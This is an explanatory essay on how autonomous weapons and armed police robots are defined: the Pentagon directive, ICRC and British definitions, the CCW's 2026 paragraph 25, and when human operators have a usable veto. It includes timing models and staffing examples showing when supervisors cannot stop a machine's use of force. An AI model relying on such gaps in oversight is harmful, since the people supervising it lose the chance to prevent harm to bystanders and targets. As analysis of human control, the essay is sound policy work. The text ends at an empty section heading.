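# When is a weapon or police robot "autonomous"? Definitions based on human input and time to intervene

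## Why the definition of "autonomous" matters

Most governments and humanitarian organisations call a weapon autonomous if it selects a target and applies force to it without a person ordering that particular shot. Police robots raise the same issue once they carry a gun, a Taser or pepper spray. Diplomats, soldiers and lawyers have argued for more than a decade without agreeing on what the word means. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, finds no universally accepted standard for deciding whether a device is a fully autonomous weapon. This matters in practice because once a treaty, a military directive or a police policy uses the word, somebody has to decide which machines it covers.

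A definition of "autonomous" has to either include or exclude the close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun that many warships carry as a last defence. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer predicts where the missile will be, and in automatic mode the gun fires, possibly before anyone in the crew has realised that an attack is under way. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation, counts such guns as autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also notes that a human operator supervises almost all weapons of this kind in real time and can step in. However, the operator may not be able to step in soon enough.

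The other machine is an imagined police drone with a Taser, described in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021). People are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns, in an abandoned building. A bystander reports trespassers, an officer sends in a drone ahead of the human police, and its camera picks up a woman shooting at a man with a rifle. The drone fires its Taser at her. The officer who launched it plays no further part in the story. The paper acknowledges that such scenes fool people too, and cites a case in which police in Sweden shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun, so giving the officer a chance to object would not have guaranteed a better outcome.

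So far, autonomous armed police robots are mostly a worry about the future. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari (2023) found in *Regulating Police Robots* that police had rarely used robots to apply force. In their best-known case, Dallas officers killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot that a person steered. But they also report that Axon announced a Taser drone as an answer to mass shootings, then paused the work without giving up the idea. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, warns that autonomous armed robots would make "split-second decisions about taking a life" based on computer programs, and says that the technology police already use malfunctions all the time.

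### The time-based definition

Both machines may act before a person can object, which is the starting point for the time-based definition. Under this definition, a device is autonomous if it adapts its reactions to changing conditions and acts without human input within a meaningful timeframe. This means that nobody contributes to the decision to act, the action comes too soon for a person to intervene, and the device responds to what its sensors detect instead of following a fixed routine.

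The wording comes from Sinclair (2018), *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, a law-review article about near-future American police robots. Sinclair assumes that a fully autonomous device will adjust its present and later reactions to changing stimuli and, without human input, act in "a timeframe in which it is meaningful for the device to do so". This timeframe concerns whether the device acts soon enough for the action to be useful, while the second condition above concerns whether a person could still have stopped it. Sinclair raises that question just before this passage, but he treats a human's power to prevent the action as something that varies among fully autonomous devices, not as something they lack by definition.

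The two readings give the same result for the ship's gun, because a shot at a missile is useful only in the seconds before impact, and the crew has only those seconds to intervene. They give different results for a patrol robot that orders a trespasser to leave, counts down two minutes aloud and then fires its Taser without asking anyone. The robot is autonomous on Sinclair's wording, because it acted in good time and no one told it to. It arguably is not on the human reading, because a supervisor had two minutes to call it off. The human reading is more useful for law and ethics, since it bears on whether anybody could have prevented the harm, but it goes beyond what Sinclair wrote. Oddly, it also means that a slow machine may not count as autonomous even if the supervisor spent those two minutes looking at another screen.

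### The machine and the person watching it

Isaacs and colleagues borrow a common description of robots as "mechanical objects that take the world in, process what they sense", and then act on the world. Engineers call this sense-think-act, or sense-process-act. In the ICRC's account of autonomous weapons, the sensing step measures things like heat, movement, shape or speed, and the processing step compares those measurements with a "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon applies force. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, and a landmine does a crude version of it with a pressure plate.

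Roboticists use "autonomy" to mean a general capacity. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators. This definition does not depend on how much time a human has to intervene. It also allows for degrees of autonomy, some of which Isaacs and colleagues describe. An operator may steer the robot by remote control, send it somewhere and override it when necessary while watching its progress, or give it a high-level goal, such as patrolling a site, and let it work on its own. The same robot can operate in all three ways during a single shift, depending on the task.

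Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it carries out one task, the use of force. Sinclair describes a small drone that keeps the best distance from a police officer by itself while a colleague at the station watches the video and controls any tools on board. He calls it semi-autonomous. The ICRC similarly does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates on its own.

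Writers on this subject usually refer to a loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person *in* the loop has the power of approval, so the machine cannot use force until they agree. A person *on* the loop has a veto, which means they watch the machine run the cycle by itself and it proceeds unless they stop it. A person *outside* the loop can neither approve the use of force nor stop it.

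A weapon that needs an operator's approval to fire can have the same screen and the same operator as one that fires unless the operator vetoes it. But if the operator is distracted or confused, or the radio link drops, only the second weapon fires. An operator who is slow to approve misses the target, but one who is slow to veto can't stop a Taser that has already gone off. A veto is therefore useful only when the operator's intervention time (the time to notice, understand, decide, give a command and have it reach the machine) fits within the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of what the machine is about to do until the effect can no longer be prevented.

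Definitions disagree about vetoes that nobody can use in practice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, cites a 2015 Human Rights Watch report that treats a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that people are effectively "out-of-the-loop". This is close to the time-based definition, though supervision can be limited for reasons other than speed. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon can be autonomous whether or not an operator can override it.

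Much of this argument is about meaningful human control, the contested standard that people must have enough information, time and power over a use of force to be accountable for it. *Operationalising human control*, an article on Grounded Curiosity, a site for military professionals, argues that earlier input cannot replace control at the moment of use, and that machines may have to run at human speed.

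### Two bodies of law and the talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law governs the use of force in armed conflict. It permits attacks on military objectives but requires the people who plan and launch them to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive. An enemy missile or radar is a military objective by its nature. An enemy soldier is also generally a lawful target, even when posing no immediate threat.

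Outside armed conflict, police use of force is governed by human rights law and each country's own law. An officer must justify force by what a particular person is doing at the time, and cannot target anyone based on status. American courts treat the use of force as a "seizure", which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids when it is unreasonable. Sinclair thinks drones raise considerably harder legal questions in the United States than on foreign battlefields, because people in the country have stronger constitutional protection. So even if the missile gun and the Taser drone both met one definition of "autonomous", the label would have quite different legal effects for each.

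States discuss the military side mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, says the group met formally for 30 days over three years. The meetings ended on 4 September 2026 with an agreed report, whose paragraph 25 gives a working characterization of a lethal autonomous weapon system. At the conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

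JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the treaty's 128 parties failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. The GGE will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, so the drafters will have to choose its wording without knowing whether it will become law.

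The ICRC, which also takes part in these talks, wants binding rules soon. Its mandate is to prevent suffering in armed conflict by promoting and strengthening humanitarian law. It defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, where "engage" means to apply force. ICRC (2026) explains that these weapons are a concern because their surroundings trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what they will hit. This problem exists at any speed, even with a mine that lies in the ground for years.

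### Three jobs for a definition

The best definition depends on what the rule using it is supposed to do. A definition can set which machines the rule covers, trigger an extra review before anyone fields a weapon that meets it, or mark what the rule forbids. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think it is a mistake to look for a single correct definition, for a similar reason. They compare it to physics, where Newton's terms are strictly wrong but still the right ones for most engineering.

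The ship's gun shows why a definition that suits a regulation may not suit a ban. Suppose a rule requires human commanders to judge the lawfulness of every attack they make with an autonomous weapon, and it uses the ICRC's broad definition. The rule would cover both the gun and landmines, which is reasonable because commanders ought to answer for both. But a ban with the same definition would force the navy to scrap its last defence against missiles. The ICRC avoids this by keeping the broad definition for scope and proposing a much narrower prohibition. It would forbid autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those designed or used to apply force against persons, and would put strict restrictions on all the others.

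A narrow definition of "autonomous" does harm when it determines which systems a policy covers. Britain's Ministry of Defence once used the word only for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Because the definition was so demanding, the declaration ruled out very little. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition because it was politically convenient. The ministry has since softened the wording.

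Errors in the definition matter less when it is used to select weapons for review. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to check every new weapon against international law, so the definition only decides which weapons get further review. Including a weapon unnecessarily adds some testing time, but missing one can put a faulty weapon into service, which is a reason to err on the side of a broad definition.

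The time-based definition is narrower than the ICRC's, but that alone does not make it suitable for a ban, because it selects machines by speed. A ban based on it would probably cover the missile gun, which is about as fast as weapons get, but not a slower machine that attacks people under a veto its operator neglects to use. The definition looks more promising as a trigger for review, because a machine that nobody can correct while it acts has to be checked beforehand.

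Some proposals for regulating police robots don't depend on whether the robot is autonomous. EFF wants to stop police from arming any robot, whether automated or remotely controlled. The Policing Project, which works on police reform in the United States, calls for a moratorium on robots that use force, lethal or less-lethal. Under either rule, the woman in the airsoft game would have a complaint no matter how long the officer had to object. Sinclair, by contrast, wants the permitted lethality to fall as autonomy rises. He would bar autonomous police robots from carrying weapons made only for killing, but he thinks it will likely be reasonable for an autonomous device to use less-than-lethal tools when it works alongside a human officer. Under such a scheme, a police department has to know whether its drone is autonomous before it can decide what to mount on it.

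## Which decisions the machine makes without a person

No existing weapon works "without human input" in the literal sense. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for enemy radars, comes about as close as any. Once launched, it detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures and dives on a match without anyone having to confirm the attack. But engineers wrote the matching software, analysts compiled the library, and an officer chose the area and ordered the launch, so the machine chooses only which radar to attack.

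In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) uses NATO's procedure to show that military doctrine treats choosing a target as a long series of steps. NATO's council approves the kinds of target its forces may consider. Staff propose specific targets, test the intelligence behind them, check that the law allows an attack, and rank them. A commander approves the final list, and the crew confirm before firing that the target in front of them is on it. In principle, a machine could perform any of these steps.

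A cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates performs none of them. A weapon that performed them all would need on-board computing close to that of an intelligence headquarters and a way to judge how far to trust each source, which Sari considers unrealistic for now. The weapons that people argue about fall between these two, because people choose the category of target and the machine finds and attacks a member of that category.

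The time-based definition doesn't specify which of these human contributions count as "input". If they all count, no machine is autonomous. If only a contribution in the last moments counts, then a homing missile that a soldier fires at a particular tank may be autonomous, since it adjusts to the tank's movements and the soldier may have no way to call it back. Neither result is very useful, and governments and the Red Cross have drawn the line at several places between these extremes.

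### The Pentagon's line: activation

The best-known definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The word "further" implies that a person switched the weapon on. Semi-autonomous weapons are intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. By these definitions, the missile fired at one tank is semi-autonomous and the Harpy is autonomous, regardless of how long either flies.

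The 2012 text, quoted in Conn's *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (2016), expressly included "human-supervised" weapons whose operators can override them. The machine still chooses the target in these weapons, because the shot goes ahead if the operator does nothing. There is also a practical reason to include them. The directive requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to a summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. If an override took a weapon out of the definition, a manufacturer could avoid the directive by adding the override it requires.

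The directive's 2023 revision deleted "human" from "human operator". This probably changed little because, as Sari points out, the directive defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) called some of the revision's new definitions and terms problematic and complained that other key terms remained ambiguous.

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and told it to review the text every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked in a letter how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement,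 so the 2023 wording still stands.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, because the push to build AI into weapons has exposed how little people agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, makes a more specific proposal. It accepts the test of selecting and engaging targets but objects that officials apply it only to the drone or missile that delivers the force. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike could pass the same test. CSIS would therefore count as autonomous any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or is the program commanding one.

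That seems right, but CSIS adds that the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader. The American program Project Maven labels objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts. Its labels can lead to a kill, but Sari classes it as decision support because at least one human decision separates its output from any use of force. If the directive treated such tools as autonomous weapons, it would no longer distinguish machines that attack from those that inform the people who attack.

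### The Red Cross and the British

The Red Cross definition has nearly the same core as the American one, and most of the legal and ethical debate rests on this shared core, according to *Filling the Empty Box*, a paper from the European Society of International Law (ESIL). In 2014 the Red Cross introduced the idea of "critical functions" to separate the tasks that raise legal and ethical concerns from others, such as navigation and self-diagnosis. The original four were acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later it broadened "select" to cover most of them, defining it as searching for or detecting, identifying and tracking a target.

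The verb "select" is broad enough to cover even a simple trigger, which is how the Red Cross can count a landmine as an autonomous weapon. Sari would leave mines out because selecting ordinarily means choosing among alternatives, and a pressure plate doesn't apply criteria or compare targets. His reading fits ordinary English better, but the person who laid the mine knows no more about its victim than the officer who launched the Harpy knows about which radar it will hit.

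Britain's 2017 definition was much stricter because it required a system to understand higher-level intent. For example, if a commander told an autonomous machine to keep the enemy from crossing a river, the machine would have to work out that this meant destroying the bridging vehicles, and then find them. A machine told to look for bridging vehicles would be merely automated.

Whether the Phalanx, the American version of the ship's close-in gun, counts as autonomous depends on the definition. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. It needs no operator input during an engagement, so it is autonomous under the American and Red Cross definitions. In 2018 British diplomats told the GGE that such systems can detect a target using parameters set by a controller, but cannot both detect and select one through their own reasoning. Britain therefore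 did not consider the gun autonomous, although nobody disagreed about what it does or what people do beforehand.

The British test measures how capable a machine is, and it roughly fits the drones that armies want. CSIS describes these as machines that take a goal, plan a route, find the target and choose how to strike, and it says that no one has fielded one that does all of this. A weapon too crude to understand an order would fail the test, but it could still pick out the wrong vehicle with nobody checking.

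### Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report

Paragraph 25 is meant to get the countries that meet in Geneva to agree on one definition. It applies the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" to a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Three sub-paragraphs qualify this definition.

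The wording remained open to change until the last week. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft's version "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. The document list from the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, shows that the chair circulated new suggestions for the paragraph on 31 August and a revised draft report on 3 September, the day before the group adopted it.

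On the final evening the chair read out several understandings of what the words mean, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The most important was that "capable of" applies to everything after it. The chair said the group had considered and rejected proposals to look at what a system was designed for or at its primary function. A navy therefore cannot exclude the Phalanx from the category by pointing out that its job is to stop missiles. A weapon with two settings, one in which an officer approves each shot and one in which it fires by itself, also belongs in the category even while the officer is approving shots, because it is still capable of firing by itself.

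The treatment of "loss of life" changed during the drafting. The chair's May 2025 text defined "lethal" as having the capacity to cause a person's death, but he dropped that definition in September as unnecessary. The version of 18 December 2025, in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), used a separate sentence to keep a system within the characterization even if someone could use it merely to injure people or destroy objects. The adopted paragraph has "loss of life" in its main sentence and also has a sub-paragraph about effects. The chair said that the two form a single package.

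This makes little difference for the ship's gun, because a gun that shoots down missiles can also shoot down a piloted aircraft. It matters more for devices that are meant not to kill. A machine that could only stun would seem to fall outside the paragraph, but Tasers occasionally kill, and the chair's statement leaves open whether a rare death makes a device "capable" of causing loss of life. The treaty deals with armed conflict, so it wouldn't cover the police drone in the airsoft game anyway. But a police department that copied the paragraph into its own policy would have to decide whether a device that rarely kills counts.

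The last phrase limits whose intervention counts. The December draft had "a human operator in the execution of these tasks", which by June 2026 had become "a human operating the system". Under either wording, writing the system's software does not count as intervention. The American directive reaches the same result with the words "once activated" and "further". Paragraph 25 has neither expression, so a sub-paragraph explains what people may do beforehand without changing the weapon's classification.

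### The dispute over "identify"

Much of the drafters' work was on one verb. Sari traces it through the drafts up to June 2026, and the table also includes the adopted text.

| Text | What the machine does without a person | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 report | identification, selection *or* engagement | |
| August 2024 | identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | |
| November 2024 | identify and/or select, and engage | no longer mentions support |
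| May 2025 | select and engage | the chair treats identifying as part of selecting |
| September 2025 | identify, select and engage | defines identifying as scanning for targets and matching them to a profile |
| December 2025 | identify, select and engage | drops that definition, keeps weapons whose target parameters people set |
| June 2026 | identify, select and engage | leaves out a weapon when people determine the specific target or group |
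| September 2026, adopted | identify, select and engage | adds "capable of", "operating together" and, in the main sentence, loss of life |

Each added verb narrows the definition. If a machine must identify, select and engage a target, all three, to count as autonomous, a human contribution to any one step might exclude the weapon. Some states wanted this narrower definition because they feared a broad one would cover homing missiles they already use lawfully. Others feared it would create a loophole. In May 2025 the chair sided with the second group and removed "identify", reasoning that a machine has to identify a target before it can select it. Several delegations objected that identifying and selecting are distinct phases of targeting.

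The Red Cross then proposed restoring the word "identify" and defining it, although its own definition had treated identifying as part of selecting since 2015. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, reports that delegations debated the chair's revision on a Thursday and the Red Cross wording the next day. The verb was kept without the proposed definition.

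Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the record. Applied to the Harpy, the word could mean detecting a radar pulse against background noise, matching the pulse to the library, recognising one radar that the operator had named in advance, compiling the library, or judging that the radar is a lawful target. The Harpy does the first two by itself. People compiled the library before launch, and no operator named a particular radar for it to find. If "identify" meant the legal judgement, the paragraph might cover no weapon, since a pattern-matcher makes no legal judgements. Only the matching sense gives the paragraph a sensible scope, and it also best fits the chair's explanation of the sub-paragraphs.

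Sari would go back to two verbs and let "select" include identifying. He thinks separating selecting from identifying leads nowhere, because a person who does either task in full has in effect picked the target. The important distinction is between the parts of the job people finish before activation and the parts they hand over to the machine. That is a fair point, and the adopted text partly reflects it by keeping the three verbs and adding a sub-paragraph on who does what.

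### A category or a specific group

Under that sub-paragraph, a weapon still meets the characterization when people determine a set of potential targets or the features that define the set. It no longer does if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group. Both cases involve human choice, so delegations asked the chair to explain the difference. He replied that a specific group is one the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon still meets the characterization if the system decides what to hit within a class of targets.

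So an officer is using an autonomous weapon if she sends a munition to destroy any tanks in the valley, but not if she sends it against six tanks that she has seen in a wood. Cases get harder to classify as the area shrinks. Suppose the order is to destroy every tank in one field in the next ten minutes, and a drone has just filmed six there. If a seventh drives in, or a farmer's tractor does, the machine decides whether to hit it. On the chair's explanation, the target seems to be a small category and not a group, but an officer who wanted to avoid the rules on autonomous weapons could easily call it a group.

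The exception is also in some tension with the words "capable of", because the main sentence depends on what a weapon can do, while the exception depends on what people did before a particular attack. A munition that can either search a valley or attack six known tanks has the capability in both cases, but the exception seems to exempt it only in the second. Although the chair asked states to read the sentences together and consistently, that does not resolve the tension.

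Even so, this criterion is better than "without human input" alone, and we could add it to the time-based definition. Input would then count only if a person had chosen the specific target. The missile fired at one tank would no longer be autonomous, but the Taser drone would be, because the officer sent it to look for trespassers and the drone chose the woman with the rifle.

Turkey recorded its own reading the same evening. It regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to later change, and says that the report creates no new legal obligations. It also understands the report's provisions on human control to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier, without requiring constant direct control. This does not contradict the sub-paragraph on target categories, because a state can accept that a weapon is autonomous when people set only its parameters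 and still maintain that setting them was enough control.

### A test on a network

Sari returned to the adopted wording in October 2026 in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. His main worry is how the wording applies to networks. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component was part of the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser. Sari doubts the chair's claim that it means the same as the old one and merely avoids terms that delegations understood differently.

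Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic-warfare feeds and reports that civilians submit through a chatbot, according to CSIS. People currently make the decisions. A typical strike with a single small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to strike. A hypothetical future version could choose a vehicle from the combined data and send the nearest drone to destroy it, without a commander or pilot.

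Paragraph 25 covers this case because the components together identify, select and engage the target, even though no single component does all three. A definition applied only to the drone could miss the case, because the drone just flies to a target that something else has chosen. CSIS wants the Pentagon to close this gap.

A weapon system's components are hard to list. An acoustic sensor may supply the vehicle's position for one strike and a satellite for the next. If either would have been enough, neither was strictly necessary, and a strict reading of "functionally integrated" might exclude both. Under "operating together", whichever one contributed presumably counts as a component, so the system's parts, which might include a civilian's phone, change from one strike to the next.

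Sari goes further and argues that the paragraph depends on capability, so it might cover individual sensors and processors simply because they *could* contribute to an attack. States might then have to review them as parts of a weapon under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol. The wording doesn't quite support this, because the combination must be capable of engaging a target, and a phone isn't. His more modest objection, that nobody can say in advance what the combination consists of, is harder to answer because a legal review needs a fixed object. The best candidate in a network like this is the software that assigns targets to weapons, since it takes part in every strike while the sensors change.

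### No definition has a time condition

None of these definitions depends on how much time a person has to intervene. The phrase "once activated" in the American directive sets an order of events but no length of time. The Red Cross and British definitions don't mention time, and neither do the main sentence of paragraph 25 or the chair's comments on it.

Time does come up in the rules for weapons that already count as autonomous. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 listed measures of human control, including limits on how long a weapon operates and either a way to deactivate it "in a timely manner" or a mechanism for it to destroy or disable itself. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) also listed "a potential for timely intervention" as a key element of human control.

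The group also suggested defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that have elements of autonomy and lack the necessary forms of human control. This would make time to intervene part of the definition again, because a weapon that nobody could stop soon enough would lack a necessary form of control. But a weapon under adequate control would then not count as autonomous, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could not require states to keep it under control.

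Leaving time out of the definition lets an official classify a weapon from its software and its orders, without measuring how fast an operator reacts or how many screens she is watching. Slow machines are also covered. A weapon that circles for an hour while its operator holds a working abort switch is autonomous under both the directive and paragraph 25 if it chooses its own targets and can kill. Under the human reading of the time-based definition, it may not be. The drawback is that a victim's family or a military lawyer who wants to know whether anybody could have stopped the attack can't tell from the label.

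Some delegations objected that, under the three-verb formula, a weapon might not count as autonomous if an officer merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. The chair's insistence on capability helps if the weapon can also fire without the officer. It doesn't help if the software always waits for her approval, because that approval counts as intervention even when she has two seconds per target and approves every one. The time-based definition has the same gap if its time condition applies only to vetoes. Closing the gap would require counting an approval as human input only when the person had enough time to refuse.

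## How much time a person needs to intervene

An officer who has two seconds to approve each target has no real chance to refuse, while one who has two hours clearly does. Anyone who applies the time-based definition therefore has to decide what to measure, and then how much time is enough.

### Too fast to stop, or too long since the last decision

So far, a machine has met the time condition when it acts too fast for anyone to stop it. But "within a meaningful timeframe" could also describe the human input. A machine would then be autonomous if it acted so long after the last input that the input was out of date.

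The problem with the ship's gun is speed, but an order can also become outdated when a person has plenty of time to intervene. Suppose a munition circles over a road for six hours. At dawn, an officer told it to attack any truck of a certain type, because only the enemy was using the road. By noon, families are fleeing along the road in the same type of truck, and the operator has had all morning to call the munition off.

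A rule about speed compares the time available to intervene with the time a person needs to do so. A rule about the age of a decision compares the time since a human last made one with how long the facts behind it stay true, which may be minutes for a moving column and years for a concrete radar station. The two rules can conflict, because a weapon that waits longer before striking gives its operator more time to stop it but also acts on an older decision.

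A recent approval can also rest on outdated information. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). According to press reports, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not published its findings. If those reports are right, somebody could have approved the strike a minute before launch and still have relied on information that was long out of date. A rule that records only when a person last pressed a button would not show how old the information was.

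States can fairly easily limit how old an order is when a weapon acts on it, by capping how long the weapon may operate after launch. A rule about how fast a weapon may act is harder to write because it depends on how fast people can think.

### Stopping, understanding and weighing

The time a person needs also depends on what "meaningful" means. It could mean being able to stop the machine, to understand what it is about to do before deciding, or to weigh whether it should do it.

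In the airsoft example, the Taser drone's supervisor can press a stop key in about a second. Working out that the woman's rifle is a replica takes longer, and might require zooming in or calling the bystander back. If the supervisor is still unsure, deciding whether to stop the drone takes even longer, because it may be about to hurt an innocent player or save a man's life.

A supervisor who can stop an armed drone from firing but has no time to understand the scene could stop every shot, but then there would be no point in arming the drone. She has to stop only the bad shots, so the power to stop the drone is of little use without time to understand the scene.

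Engineers who study self-driving cars make a similar distinction. In "conditionally automated" driving, the car drives itself but alerts the driver to take over when it can't handle a situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that researchers disagree about when a driver has taken over. Some measure the time until the driver's hands reach the wheel, which is about the same in every situation, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Others measure the time until the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10% of its travel. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that take-over time alone doesn't show whether a takeover was safe, because safety also depends on how well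 the driver understood the situation.

### A test for a usable veto

In symbols, a veto is usable only if T ≤ W, where W is the intervention window and T is the intervention time:

The time a person needs to intervene (T) is the time it takes them to notice the situation, understand it, decide what to do and give the command, plus the time the command takes to arrive.

Understanding the situation and deciding what to do are usually the largest and least predictable parts of the time a person needs to intervene. Someone estimating that time can set both close to zero only if they require nothing more than that a person be able to stop the machine.

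Designers can increase the time available to intervene and reduce the time a person needs. A drone that announces its target ten seconds before firing leaves more time than one that gives no warning, and a better display helps a person understand the situation faster. Automation can also leave people more time to act by delivering information sooner. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan relays a general's claim that AI cut the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

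The window also depends on what the person is trying to prevent. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, count at least 30 countries with "human-supervised" defences against attacks that arrive too quickly for a human to respond. Supervision here probably means that the operator can't prevent the first shot but can switch off a malfunctioning gun before it fires at a second target. If the gun starts shooting at friendly aircraft, this could protect the others but not the people in the first one. The time-based definition concerns each use of force, so it should use the window for the individual shot.

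Neither T nor W is a fixed number. The same supervisor may need three seconds for one scene and twenty for another, and a fast target leaves less time than a slow one. A more realistic version of the test is that the probability of being too slow must not exceed some acceptable rate:

P(T > W) ≤ ε.

Even a small failure rate makes at least one failure likely over many cases. If a supervisor is too slow in 2 out of 100 cases where she should stop the machine, the chance that she is too slow at least once in 50 such cases is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

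The choice of ε depends on how bad a missed veto would be and how often the machine needs one, and no experiment can settle it. Suppose a machine picks the wrong target one time in ten, and its supervisor is too slow two times in a hundred. If these failures are independent, 2 in every 1,000 target selections will be mistakes that she had no time to stop. But they probably aren't independent, because a confusing scene is likely both to cause the machine to err and to slow the supervisor down. A manufacturer that times its operators on clear, easy scenes will therefore overestimate the veto's reliability.

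### One supervisor and five drones

The test also depends on how many machines a person watches. Suppose each drone warns its supervisor 30 seconds before it fires, and she needs 8 seconds to review the case and send a command. With one drone, she has 22 seconds to spare. If five drones send warnings at the same moment, she has to handle them one after another.

| Drone | Review ends, one supervisor | Review ends, two supervisors |
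|---|---|---|
| A | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| B | 16 seconds | 8 seconds |
| C | 24 seconds | 16 seconds |
| D | 32 seconds, too late | 16 seconds |
| E | 40 seconds, too late | 24 seconds |

One supervisor can review only three of the five drones in time, since 30 divided by 8 is 3.75. Drones D and E fire before she finishes reviewing them. Two supervisors can review all five in time. If the drones had needed approval to fire, D and E would have waited.

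Average workload is a poor guide to whether the supervisor will have time to intervene, because drones watching the same crowd tend to alert her at the same time, for example when a firework goes off and everybody runs. If each drone instead alerted her once every ten minutes, always at a different moment, she would be busy for 40 seconds out of 600, and her manager might well give her more drones.

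Under the time-based definition, the same drone can be autonomous or not depending on who is at work that day, and its classification could change when a supervisor takes a break. This is a serious fault if the definition has to classify a product, because a police department can't tell from the specifications whether it is buying an autonomous drone. A department could also get a permit by promising to have two supervisors on duty and later schedule only one.

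In a rule about how people use the drone, it is useful for the label to depend on the number of supervisors, because Drone D is more dangerous with one than with two. A definition based only on the drone's software would not reflect this difference. The sensible solution is to apply the label to the drone, radio link and crew together. A regulator could approve up to three drones per supervisor and treat any larger group as autonomous, much as aviation authorities set a minimum crew for an aircraft.

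Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system, and recommends certification before the government awards a contract. Staffing is an exception, because a commander can change it quickly. But the design determines the warning time, the display and the delay on the communications link, so the people certifying the system are best placed to work out how many machines one person can handle.

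### Drivers and police officers

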